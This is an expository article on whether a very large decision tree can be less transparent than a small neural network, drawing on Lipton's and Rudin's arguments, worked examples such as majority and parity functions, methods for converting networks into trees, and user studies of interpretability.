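# Whether a large decision tree is more transparent than a small neural network

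## What is being compared, and what does "transparent" mean?

Decision trees and neural networks are machine-learning models that take a list of values describing a case, such as readings from an industrial plant's sensors, and return an output, such as a diagnosis or a command to a valve. Surveys usually class decision trees as transparent, meaning that a person can see how they produce an output, and neural networks as opaque, or "black boxes". This classification takes little account of size, although a tree can have thousands of branches and a network can consist of a single unit with a dozen weights. It is an open question which of those two a person can better understand, check and correct, and the answer matters in practice when the model runs a power grid, a plant or a vehicle.

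### Trees, networks and policies

A decision tree puts an input through a sequence of tests. Each test usually compares one variable with one threshold (is the pressure above 150?), and the answer determines which test comes next. The sequence ends at a leaf, which holds the output. The route from the top of the tree to one leaf is a path, or branch, and a reader can write it out as an if-then rule. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, a philosophical study of simple models, gives the geometrical picture: the tests cut the space of possible inputs into boxes, and the tree has one fixed output in each box. In symbols,

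f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ),

where Rᵢ is a box, cᵢ is its output, and I equals 1 if the input x lies in the box and 0 if it does not. Only one term of the sum is ever different from zero, so a person working out a single output can follow one path and ignore the rest of the tree. CART, a widely used fitting algorithm from 1984, builds the tree from the top down. It tries every variable and every threshold in the data, keeps the split that leaves the smallest error, and repeats the search inside each half. A pruning step afterwards removes splits that add little.

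A neural network works by arithmetic. The standard building block is the ReLU unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

In a network with a hidden layer, several units receive the same inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of their results. For all inputs that activate the same units, the network reduces to one linear formula, and this set of inputs is called a linear region. A small network has between one and a few hundred units.

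When a model controls a system, its policy is the rule that maps the system's observed state to an action. A controller runs the policy, and an operator is responsible for the system but may not know any machine learning. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) includes a very small policy for MountainCar, an exercise in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. The policy computes three scores from the car's position and velocity and takes the action with the highest score. One score is 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575. Although this policy is linear and has no hidden units, it gives a fair idea of what reading weights involves, since its nine numbers are all visible but unlabelled.

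Good tree policies are hard to train directly, so engineers often train a network first and then copy it into a tree, a process called distillation. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) let the trained network run the system, record its action in each state it reaches, and fit a tree to these pairs. Then they let the tree run the system, record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches, add the new pairs to the old ones, and fit again. After several rounds they keep the best tree. The repetition matters because a tree that errs slightly can drift into states the network never visited, for which the first batch of data has no examples. They also sample more heavily the states in which a wrong action would do the most harm, and report that this makes the trees about ten times smaller. Their trees had under 1,000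 nodes, counting both tests and leaves.

Current examples are similar in size. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) distilled a network with two hidden layers of 256 units into a tree with 100 leaves and paths of up to 18 tests. The network reroutes power on a simulated grid of 14 substations. The tree's fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the network, was 78.3%. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) allowed trees of up to 1,024 leaves. For CartPole, where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the fitting algorithm used far more leaves than the task needed, and pruning cut the tree to eight leaves and then to six without loss of performance. A large leaf count can therefore reflect the limit an engineer set, so it is worth checking whether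 anyone has tried pruning the tree before calling a task too complicated for a readable one.

### Lipton's three notions of transparency

The best-known challenge to the usual classification is Lipton's (2016) conceptual essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. It criticizes researchers for calling models interpretable without saying what they mean, and distinguishes three notions of transparency by what a person is supposed to understand.

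*Simulatability* is transparency of the whole model, which in the strictest sense means that a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton makes this more testable by saying that a person given the input and the model's parameters should be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time.

*Decomposability* requires each part of the model, meaning every input, parameter and calculation, to have its own intuitive explanation. A tree node that picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150 meets this requirement. A node that tests a heavily engineered or anonymous variable does not, even if the test is simple, because the reader cannot tell what the variable stands for.

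*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on previously unseen data. No such guarantee existed for deep networks when Lipton wrote. Later papers use the term more loosely. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) applies it to how the trained model turns an input into an output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which sorts its candidate models by Lipton's three notions, uses it in much the same way. Under this looser definition, almost any model with published weights could qualify, so it matters which meaning an author intends.

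Lipton then distinguishes two ways to measure simulatability, by the total size of the model or by the work needed for one prediction. A tree can score differently on the two, because its number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of a path. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten tests for any one prediction. For a standard network the two measures mostly move together, since each prediction uses all the weights.

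Lipton concedes that what counts as a "reasonable" time is subjective, but he argues that human capacity is limited enough that the disagreement can span only a few orders of magnitude. Past some size, then, any model is too large for a person to work through in a reasonable time. He concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that a deep enough tree could count as "less transparent than comparatively compact neural networks". In an earlier KDnuggets post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, he had remarked that even a single tree might stop being interpretable if it grew too large. When *ACM Queue* published the essay in 2018, Lipton kept the comparison between trees and networks almost word for word.

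Lipton claimed only that some deep trees could be less transparent than some compact networks, though people sometimes overstate this. He argued for the claim but ran no experiment with readers, and he did not say at what sizes a tree would become less transparent than a network. His essay covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce labelled examples, and does not address control. The claim is easiest to support if transparency is measured by a model's total size. A very large tree may still do well if the measure is the work needed to make one prediction.

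Kohler and colleagues applied the distinction to policies and tried to measure it without human readers. They rewrote trees, linear rules and small ReLU networks as plain step-by-step programs, then recorded how long each program took to produce one action and how many bytes it occupied. Trees ran faster than networks, but networks could take up fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters. The result fits Lipton's distinction, although a processor's running time is a very indirect measure of a person's effort.

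*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) measures total size and work per prediction more directly, as the number of rules in the policy and the average number of conditions checked per decision. One rule-based policy for the video game Seaquest had only 16 rules but needed 23.56 checks per decision on average. A small model can thus require many steps per prediction, unlike a large decision tree, which checks only a few of its many nodes.

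### The common ranking and Rudin's argument

Lipton's position conflicts with the widely shared view that decision trees are more transparent than neural networks. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) calls it a convention to regard decision trees as transparent and deep learning as opaque. A summary table in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* lists trees as capable of all three kinds of transparency and multi-layer networks as capable of none. Kohler and colleagues cite several user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than models built on equations, including neural networks.

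The surveys accept much of Lipton's point. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* counts a single-unit network as simulatable, but not a rule system with too many rules. It also describes how a tree loses transparency as it grows. A small tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and an even larger one with complex relations between its features is only algorithmically transparent. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* explains the convention of ranking trees above networks partly by noting that hardly anyone deploys a single-unit network. The ranking is therefore a fair summary of the models people normally meet, which are modest trees and large networks, but it is little help in comparing a huge tree with a tiny network. It has also been repeated so often that it looks better supported than it is. Ringer and Tokic write that human-subject studies have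 consistently favoured trees over neural policies, but one of the two works they cite for this is Lipton's essay, which contains no such study and argues nearly the opposite.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions on parole, medical treatment or credit should be made with models that a person can read, as decision trees are meant to be, rather than with a black box and a second model to explain it. She reasons that the explanation cannot match the black box everywhere, since if it did the black box would be unnecessary, and that an explanation that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. She adds that on structured data with meaningful variables, readable models are often just as accurate.

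When a tree is distilled from a network, this objection applies only if the network remains the controller and the tree merely explains it. A fidelity of 78.3% is then a serious defect. If the tree replaces the network as controller, anyone who reads the tree is reading the model that actually runs.

Rudin's argument is no defence of huge trees, however. Among the models she recommends for structured data are sparse ones, on the ground that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, give or take two. She proposes choosing a logical model, such as a tree, by minimising

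(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model),

where size can be the number of leaves. With λ at 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. She faults CART by name for producing models that may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy, and CART is the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues use to grow their distilled trees. Her definition of a black box is revealing too: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, or a proprietary one. Neither part mentions neural networks, and a network of one unit with published weights would seem to fall under neither.

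Rudin does allow for large models in one respect. An appendix describes models that would fill several pages but still give each person affected a very short explanation. A lender's model might contain hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, but a rejected applicant needs to see only one that applies. A large tree can also be transparent in this sense, if transparency is judged by the work needed to follow a single prediction.

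### Eleven alarms

Suppose a plant has eleven alarms, each either on (1) or off (0), and the controller must shut the plant down if at least six are on. Majority functions like this are a common teaching example. Course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) use one to compare a decision tree with a single neural network unit, and Weatherwax (2009) provides code that reproduces a similar comparison with eleven inputs.

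One ReLU unit is enough. Give each alarm a weight of 1 and set the constant to −5:

max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₁ − 5).

The model consists of eleven equal weights and a threshold. Its output is positive when six or more alarms are on and zero otherwise, and the plant shuts down whenever the output is positive.

A tree that tests one alarm at a time fares very differently. A path can end only when the answer is certain, which happens on finding the sixth alarm that is on or the sixth that is off. Before that point the path has met at most five of each, and the untested alarms could still tip the result either way. Every path therefore has between 6 and 11 tests. To count the leaves that order a shutdown, suppose the sixth "on" turns up at test k. The other five must lie somewhere among the first k − 1 tests, and there are C(k − 1, 5) ways to place them, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose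 r things out of n. For k from 6 to 11 this gives

1 + 6 + 21 + 56 + 126 + 252 = 462 = C(11, 5).

By symmetry, another 462 leaves end in the decision to keep the plant running, so the tree has 2 × C(11, 5) = 924 leaves and 923 tests. The order of the tests does not change the total. Unlike in the CartPole case, pruning does not help, because any smaller tree gives the wrong answer for some pattern of alarms. Other functions favour the tree just as strongly, so this example shows what can happen, not what usually happens.

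A single prediction takes little work to follow in either model. The network's reader counts the alarms that are on and compares the count with six. The tree's reader answers between 6 and 11 yes-or-no questions and does no arithmetic. If all 2,048 alarm patterns were equally common, a prediction would take about 9.3 tests on average. In a plant where alarms are rare, it would nearly always take six. The tree may suit a reader who is uncomfortable with arithmetic, provided they can keep their place in a diagram with 923 tests.

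Both models are also decomposable. The test "Is alarm 7 on?" is easy to understand, and a weight of 1 means that the alarm counts once. But the parts differ in how much they reveal about the whole model. If the tree tests the alarms in a fixed order, the question about alarm 11 occurs in 252 separate places. To make the controller ignore that alarm but still require six of the others, an engineer would have to replace all 252 tests with a leaf that keeps the plant running. In the network, the engineer would change one weight from 1 to 0. However, the network is this clear because its weights are equal, and a trained unit with a weight of −30.830 on velocity is much harder to put into words.

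Lipton's algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm, so it doesn't apply when a person writes both models by hand. If a computer learned them from data, the single unit could have the same guarantees as linear models, but a network with a hidden layer would not. The steps of CART, a tree-learning algorithm, are simple to follow, but small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree. Rudin acknowledges this instability but considers it an advantage, because an expert can choose the most readable of several equally accurate trees. For the alarms, an expert would have no small tree to choose, because every correct tree has at least 924 leaves.

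The two models differ greatly in total size. The network fits on one line, and anyone who reads that line has the rule. The tree would fill nineteen pages at fifty leaves to a page, and a reader would have to work out the rule by noticing that every path stops at the sixth alarm of one kind. On Rudin's own criterion, the tree also scores worse than a one-leaf tree that never shuts the plant down, even though the one-leaf tree is wrong half the time. With λ at 0.01 and all patterns equally common, the exact tree scores 9.24 and the one-leaf tree scores 0.51.

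## When does a small network need a huge tree, and the reverse?

The eleven-alarm plant needed either a network with one unit or a tree with 924 leaves. That one example doesn't show how large the gap can get, or whether a tree can ever be smaller than a network by a similar margin. We can answer both questions fairly exactly using a few simple functions, because mathematics determines the size of the smallest correct tree for a given function.

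### Parity

The parity of a list of bits is odd if the list contains an odd number of ones, and even otherwise. Flipping any one bit changes the parity, so every path in a decision tree that computes it has to test all n bits. The tree therefore has 2ⁿ leaves, the most any tree over n bits could need. For ten bits, this means 1,024 leaves and 1,023 tests.

A network needs only n ReLU units. Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026), in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds*, prove this with a network in which every hidden unit receives the same sum of the inputs. In a version for bits with the values 0 and 1, let s = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, which is the number of ones. Hidden unit j computes

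hⱼ = max(0, s − j + 1),

and the output is

h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃ − 2h₄ + …, up to hₙ.

If the input has no 1s, every unit gives 0 and so does the output. With one 1, only h₁ is active and the output is 1. With two 1s the output is 2 − 2 = 0, and with three it is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Each additional 1 activates another unit, which reverses the direction of the output, so the output alternates between 0 and 1 as the count rises. In effect, the network counts the 1s. For ten bits it has 121 parameters: 100 input weights, all equal to 1, ten hidden constants, ten output weights and one output constant.

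A decision tree for parity must be large even if some errors are allowed. Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size*, prove that a tree with L leaves gives the wrong parity for at least (2ⁿ − L)/2 of the n-bit inputs. This is because a leaf whose path skips a bit covers equal numbers of odd and even inputs, so it is wrong for half of them. With ten bits, a tree of 512 leaves is wrong for at least 256 of the 1,024 inputs. A tree of 100 leaves is wrong for at least 462, which is little better than random guessing.

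Part of the tree's size, however, comes from the convention that branches may split but never rejoin. Computing parity only requires tracking whether the count so far is odd or even. A decision diagram, which is a tree whose branches may rejoin, therefore needs only two tests at each level after the first, or 19 tests for ten bits. Merging identical subtrees in the same way reduces the alarm tree from 923 tests to 36, so a huge tree is worth checking for them before giving up on it.

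Training may not find a small network even when one exists. Peri and colleagues trained networks with 10 and 16 hidden units on every possible input, for lists of up to 17 bits. The ten-unit network did not learn ten-bit parity, although suitable weights exist, and extra units made learning easier. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) describes a four-unit network for three-bit parity but reports that its trained networks did not find this solution. CART also has trouble with parity, because splitting on any single bit leaves exactly half the inputs odd on each side, so no first split reduces the error.

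### Slanted boundaries

Few real controllers compute parity, but many compare two measurements. Suppose a valve should open whenever the pressure x₁ in one tank exceeds the pressure x₂ in another. One ReLU unit, max(0, x₁ − x₂), is positive in exactly these cases. On a graph of the two pressures, the boundary is a diagonal line, which a tree that tests one variable at a time can only approximate with a staircase of horizontal and vertical segments.

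The number of steps the staircase needs depends on the error an engineer will accept. If both pressures range evenly from 0 to 1, a tree can cut x₁ into k equal strips and compare x₂ with each strip's midpoint. This takes 2k leaves and misclassifies 1/(4k) of the square. An error of 1% requires 50 leaves, and 0.1% requires 500. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) point out in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* that no finite number of leaves makes the tree exact.

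This matters in a control task from their experiments, in which a simulated sheepdog has to collect scattered sheep and then drive the flock to a target. For each of the two jobs, they trained ten networks with four inputs, two hidden layers of five units and four outputs, for a total of 79 parameters per network. Then they copied the networks into single-variable trees with C5, another standard tree-learning algorithm. The trees averaged 791 leaves for collecting and 1,098 for driving, but still disagreed with the networks in about 6% and 7% of the sampled states, respectively.

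When the network's decision boundary does not slant, the tree can be tiny. On a data set about room occupancy, C5 trees with an average of 2.5 leaves agreed with the networks in 99.95% of cases. Nguyen and colleagues had also given these networks ten hidden units. The number of units is therefore a poor guide to the size of the tree, which depends on how the boundary is oriented relative to the individual variables.

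### Lists of exceptions

Trees work best when the rules are largely unrelated. Suppose a controller checks 20 safety rules in order. Each rule compares a different sensor with its own threshold and prescribes its own pump setting. If no rule applies, the pump runs at its normal speed. As a tree, this is a single chain of 20 tests with 21 leaves. Writing it down takes a variable and a threshold for each test and a setting for each leaf, or 61 entries in total.

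*Programming by Rewards* (2020) and *TreeGrad* (2019) both describe a standard way to rewrite a tree as a network. One layer has a unit for each test, and the next has a unit for each leaf. In the simplest version these are step units, which output 1 if their weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Each leaf unit takes in the results of the tests on its path and outputs 1 only if every result is the one that leads to that leaf. The final output is the sum of the leaf settings, each multiplied by the output of its leaf unit. For the twenty rules, this requires 41 units with 312 non-zero weights and constants, about five times as many numbers as the tree has.

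Some lists need only a much smaller network. If every sensor gives only a yes or a no, and the pump can only be on or off, one step unit is enough. The last rule gets a weight of 2, the rule before it 4, and so on up to 1,048,576 for the first rule. The weight is positive if the rule turns the pump on and negative if it turns it off. A constant of 1 or −1 supplies the default. Each rule then outweighs all the later ones together, so the network keeps the list's order of priority. This network has 21 numbers and is shorter than the tree, but the tree is easier to read, because few readers would recognise a list of priorities in a row of doubling weights.

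The standard encoding also limits how much smaller a tree can be than an equivalent network, counting leaves in the tree and units in the network. A tree with L leaves has L − 1 tests, so 2L − 1 step units are always enough to reproduce it. There is no comparable limit in the other direction, because a small network can compute parity, which requires a huge tree if each test uses a single variable.

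Engineers often train networks far larger than the task requires, and a tree can then perform as well with far fewer parameters. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) started from a MountainCar network with 1,419 parameters. Trees with 330 to 570 parameters, counting two for each test, matched it or did slightly better. For CartPole, a tree with three tests, or six parameters, got the same perfect score as a network with 38,531. These comparisons reflect common practice, but they don't establish how small a network could be for either task. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) tested much smaller networks, including a MountainCar controller with one hidden unit and CartPole controllers with as few as eight.

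### Counting linear regions

A compact network can still behave in many different ways. Each ReLU unit switches between zero and active where its weighted sum equals zero. With two inputs this boundary is a straight line, and with more inputs it is the flat equivalent of a line in a higher dimension. The boundaries of all the units together cut the space of inputs into the network's linear regions. For one hidden layer of k units and d inputs, a classical result in geometry puts the largest possible number of regions at

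C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d).

Three units and two inputs give at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, the number of pieces into which three straight cuts can divide a sheet of paper. A network with 16 units and four inputs, the number that CartPole has, can reach

1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517 regions.

With a single output this network has only 97 parameters: 64 input weights, 16 hidden constants, 16 output weights and an output constant.

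The formula gives a maximum, and a network may have far fewer regions. The parity network for ten bits has ten parallel boundaries, which create 11 regions, although the formula allows 1,024. A controller may also use only a few of its regions in operation.

The number of regions in a network can be much smaller than the number of leaves an ordinary tree needs to match it. The parity network has 11 regions, but its tree has 1,024 leaves. The unit that compares two pressures has two regions, but no finite tree of single-variable tests matches it exactly. Regions do correspond closely to leaves if the tree's tests can use weighted sums, and exact conversions of networks into trees rely on this correspondence.

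### Turning a network into a tree

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to convert a neural network into a decision tree. The top of the tree tests whether the weighted sum of the first hidden unit is positive. Both branches then test the second unit, and so on through the first layer. Each path through these tests determines which first-layer units are active, so the weighted sum in each second-layer unit is a linear formula in the original inputs. The tree tests these formulas next. After the test for the last hidden unit, each leaf holds the linear formula that the network uses for all inputs that reach it.

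Converting a ReLU network into a decision tree is exact, unlike distillation, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves this for all feedforward ReLU networks. But the tree can be enormous, because it has one level for each hidden unit and up to 2ᵐ leaves for m units. A first layer of 64 units can already produce 2⁶⁴ branches.

Many of these branches are impossible to reach. For example, Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute y = x². The full tree had 16 leaves, but some of its paths tested whether x was below 0.32 after establishing that it was below −1.16. Removing such redundant tests left five leaves, each with a straight-line formula for one stretch of the curve. The stretches to the left and right of zero did not match, which made it easy to see that the network had missed the symmetry of x². This tree is unusually readable because the network has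 only one input, so every weighted sum reduces to a threshold on x.

Chang and colleagues automate the pruning for controllers with an algorithm that adds a branch only if some input could reach it. For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the tree's size then grows only polynomially with layer width. In the 16-unit network above, testing every unit on every path would give 65,536 leaves, but at most 2,517 combinations of active units can occur.

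*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) saves more by building only the paths that the training data use. It estimates that this method could convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes, while the method of Nguyen and colleagues would take some 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. New inputs may need paths the tree lacks, which the algorithm can add later. The missing paths are a serious gap for someone checking a controller, because they cover situations that did not come up in training.

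None of this makes the network much easier to read. Aytekin converted a second small network, which separates two interlocking crescents of points, into a tree whose tests include −0.98x − 0.49y + 0.95 > 0 and −1.6x + 0.2y − 0.07 > 0. If x and y were a temperature and a flow rate, neither sum would have an obvious name. The nodes fail Lipton's requirement of decomposability in the same way as the hidden units they came from. Deeper nodes can be harder to interpret, because their weights combine those of several units and appear nowhere in the original network.

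The converted tree also contains more numbers than the network. For the crescents, the tree had 39 parameters and the network had 15. If the 16-unit network had all 2,517 possible regions, the tree's leaves alone would hold 12,585 numbers, five for each linear formula, compared with 97 in the network. Jaakkola and Lee explain in *Locally Constant Networks* that M units can represent a tree of weighted-sum tests with 2ᴹ leaves because the branches share parameters. The conversion loses this saving because it writes out every combination separately.

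In the sheepdog experiments, the exact trees agreed with the networks everywhere and had only 232 and 282 rules, compared with 791 and 1,098 leaves for the single-variable trees. But their rules were harder to read, because each had nine conditions, all weighted sums, while a rule from the single-variable trees had about five conditions, each on one variable. Monke and colleagues concede that their own trees are "possibly too complex to understand", and use them to calculate how much each input matters instead of presenting them to readers.

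Aytekin's title is therefore correct about what networks can compute, but this does not imply that networks are as transparent as the trees people usually have in mind. Converting a network to a tree helps computation more than human understanding. A decision in the crescent tree took about 8 multiplications and additions on average, versus 25 in the network, and Chang and colleagues could verify some converted controllers much faster than the originals.

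### How to measure size

Leaves, units and parameters are not interchangeable, although the comparison so far has treated them as if they were. A leaf holds one output, while a unit with a hundred inputs holds a hundred weights. Parameter counts also depend on conventions. Dahlin and colleagues count two parameters for each test in an ordinary tree and none for the leaves, although a reader has to read the leaves too. A raw count also doesn't reflect patterns among the parameters. The ten-bit parity network has 121 parameters, but two short formulas describe it completely, whereas a reader would have to go through 121 unrelated weights one by one.

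Kohler and colleagues measured total size and work per decision separately. They distilled about 40,000 policies from trained networks, for tasks that ranged from CartPole and other simple control problems to simulated robots and Atari games. The policies were linear rules, ordinary trees, trees with weighted-sum tests, and ReLU networks. They had to write every policy out as a plain program, because when they ran the policies from standard software libraries, policies of the same type got almost the same scores however many parameters they had.

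Trees were faster per decision and networks sometimes took up fewer bytes, but no type of policy was best for every task. Whether performance was weighed against speed or size, the best balance came from a network in LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land safely, and from a tree in the video game Pong. None of the policies tested reached the target score in Seaquest, where the policy receives 180 values describing the state of the game. The number of these values was the best predictor of how long a good policy took to reach a decision.

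A third measurement was the time taken by formal verification, in which software proves that a policy will never take a certain action in a certain range of states. The software might check, for example, whether the lander ever pushes downwards when it is close to the ground. Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random questions of this kind for each task and timed the cases in which the software proved that the action could not occur. Verification time fell exponentially as the networks became faster and smaller. They timed only networks, because trees require different verification software and the times would not have been comparable. The result favours small networks over large ones, but it does not show whether trees are easier to verify.

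The study's trees had at most 128 nodes, so it did not test trees with thousands of branches, for which Lipton's argument is strongest. Some of the trees it did test were still longer than comparable networks when written out, which suggests that even a modest tree can exceed a network in total size.

Kohler and colleagues regard their measurements as sound partly because the results fit earlier views. The running times are consistent with user studies that favour trees, and the program sizes are consistent with Lipton's view. Because the two measures support different sides, they cannot settle which side is right. They also did not ask anyone to read the programs, so it remains unknown whether either measure predicts how well a person would understand them.

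## What happens when people try to use each model?

Unlike Kohler and colleagues, other researchers have tested people directly. They show participants a model on a screen, ask questions about it, and record the answers, the time taken and the participants' opinions. Most of these experiments measure one narrow skill, predicting what a model will do with a particular input. This is close to Lipton's simulatability, when that is measured by the work needed for one prediction.

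### Working out one prediction

Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and showed each a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, in random order. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, so it is equivalent to a network with a single unit. For each model, participants worked out the yes-or-no output for one input, then worked out the new output after one of the input's values changed slightly. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had answered to the best of their ability.

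The researchers used artificial data so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge. Each input was a set of whole numbers labelled a, b and so on. According to the paper, each input had two, four or eight numbers, although the sample screen for logistic regression lists five. In the simplest data set, the right answer depended only on whether one number was negative. In the other three, the researchers rotated the data so that the boundary between yes and no ran at a slant. Every model got at least 99% of the test cases right. The researchers chose the questions so that guessing would be right half the time.

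Participants saw the tree as an ordinary branching diagram. For the other two models they filled in a worksheet, multiplying and adding one line at a time. The number of correct answers, out of 930, was as follows:

| Model | Correct by hand | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
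| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People clearly did best with the tree. Friedler and colleagues conclude that participants did no better than chance with the network after the change, but that conclusion depends on a strict correction for the 28 statistical tests they considered. The corrected p-value is 0.78. Without the correction it would be about 0.028, which many researchers would accept as evidence that participants did slightly better than chance. The gap between the network and the tree is far too large for the correction to matter.

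The result for logistic regression is at least as relevant to Lipton's comparison. Logistic regression is a network with a single unit, the smallest possible, and surveys count it as simulatable, yet people followed the tree more reliably. Some of the trees may also have been fairly large. The paper does not report how many leaves they had, but the researchers set no limit on depth, and in three of the four data sets the trees had to approximate a slanted boundary. A tree for the valve that compares two pressures needs 50 leaves for an error of 1%, so these trees could plausibly have had dozens. If so, participants found it easier to trace a path through a tree with dozens of leaves than to do a few multiplications.

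### What the worksheet required

The network in this experiment was small, but its exact size is unclear. The text describes one hidden layer of three ReLU units, and Slack, Friedler and colleagues repeat this in a shorter workshop paper with the same title, but the sample worksheet has two hidden layers of three units each. With two inputs, the second layer increases the number of weights and constants from 13 to 25, and the number of multiplications per prediction from nine to 18. In the last step, participants typed a formula with an exponent into Google's search bar, although the sign of the previous line's result already determined the answer.

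The sample worksheet gives all the weights, so it is possible to check what this network does. From the inputs a and b, the first layer computes

f = max(0, −2.42a + 0.84)

g = max(0, −0.21a + 0.05b − 0.58)

h = max(0, 1.32a + 0.06b + 0.31).

The second layer computes

k = max(0, −1.02f − 0.89g + 0.81h + 4.09)

l = max(0, −0.39f − 0.23g + 0.31h − 0.73),

and its third unit always gives zero. The answer is yes if 2k + 0.57l is at least 4.78.

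For whole numbers between −400 and 400, a range that covers nearly all the data, these formulas give yes if a is zero or more and no if a is negative, whatever the value of b. A tree can express this rule with one test and two leaves, and a participant who knew the rule could have answered both questions at a glance.

This example supports both sides. The rule is hard to see in the weights, and presumably few participants found it while filling in the boxes, which is a weakness of networks as people usually encounter them. But a participant could also complete every line correctly and still have no idea what the network does, so correct hand calculation is weak evidence of understanding. The same is true of trees, because someone who follows one path to the right leaf may know nothing about the other leaves.

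Friedler and colleagues say that their results apply to the models together with the way they were presented, and they deliberately avoided pictures that would give participants a higher-level view of a model. The network had two inputs, so a graph could have shown all of its decisions at once. But a tree diagram is useful without such a graph, and an operator with a printout and no software would be in much the same position as the participants.

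### Counting operations

Friedler and colleagues also looked for a number that could predict how hard a model is to follow. They counted the operations a computer carries out to process one input. In a tree, each test on the path takes three operations: one to look up a value, one to check whether the path has reached a leaf, and one to choose a branch. Their sample tree needs 17 operations for an answer five tests down and 32 for an answer ten tests down. Both figures fit the formula

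operations = 3 × (number of tests on the path) + 2.

The operation count includes only the steps on the path an input takes through the tree. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves would need 32 operations for any input, the same as the deeper answer in the sample. The alarm tree, with 924 leaves, would need between 20 and 35. If the operation count is a good guide to difficulty, one prediction is no harder to follow in a huge tree than in a modest one with equally long paths.

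As the number of steps rose, participants took longer with all three kinds of model. Their accuracy also clearly fell with trees, but it showed no clear trend with logistic regression or networks, perhaps because the number of steps varied much less within each of those. The step counts for logistic regression and networks also did not overlap, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using a network from the effect of having more steps. The natural next experiment would test networks and trees of matched difficulty, which this one did not do.

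The researchers dropped a planned data set with ten inputs because the survey took most people in pilot studies 20 to 30 minutes, and some much longer. More inputs would probably have widened the tree's advantage, since each one adds a multiplication for every unit in the network's first layer. The researchers also lost the answers for two of the eight inputs to one of the trees because of a fault in the survey, though this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

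### Reading a controller

The models in that experiment only classified numbers. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) tested control policies for CartPole, the pole-balancing task, on 15 people. Each participant saw a decision tree, a decision list (a single chain of tests, like the pump rules) and a network. For each one, they predicted the policy's action in five states and then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" from 1 to 7.

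Participants rated the tree and the list well above the network and finished sooner with both. These differences were statistically significant despite the small group. But Silva and colleagues do not report how many predictions were correct, so it is unknown whether the participants who felt they understood a policy could predict it.

The comparison favored the network in some ways. The original CartPole network had no hidden layer, and Silva and colleagues simplified it further by limiting its weights to two possible values, to make the arithmetic less frustrating. They also left out activation functions such as ReLU, and without these any network is a linear formula. When participants saw the original network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. People who dislike even the simplified network are unlikely to like a controller with hidden units any better.

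But because of the simplification, participants did not read the network that balanced the pole. The tree was an actual controller and scored 499.5 points on average, compared with 500 for the original network. Silva and colleagues give no score for the simplified network. An engineer who checked the simplified network would learn little about the safety of the original, for the same reason that a distilled tree is a poor guide to a network it matches imperfectly.

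### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Neither experiment varied the size of a tree while holding everything else constant. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) find it hard to imagine that anyone could interpret a tree of 5,000 nodes as easily as one of five. They add that it is unclear whether designers should worry more about the number of nodes or the length of the paths, which is the central question for a huge tree with short paths.

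Their own experiments, published as *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), used decision sets, which are collections of separate if-then rules. Participants read rules about the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens. Depending on the question, they chose a suitable item, checked a suggested one, or decided whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a difference. The researchers varied the number of rules from two to ten. They also varied how often the relevant conditions appeared and how many intermediate concepts (terms that each stand for a combination of several inputs) the rules used.

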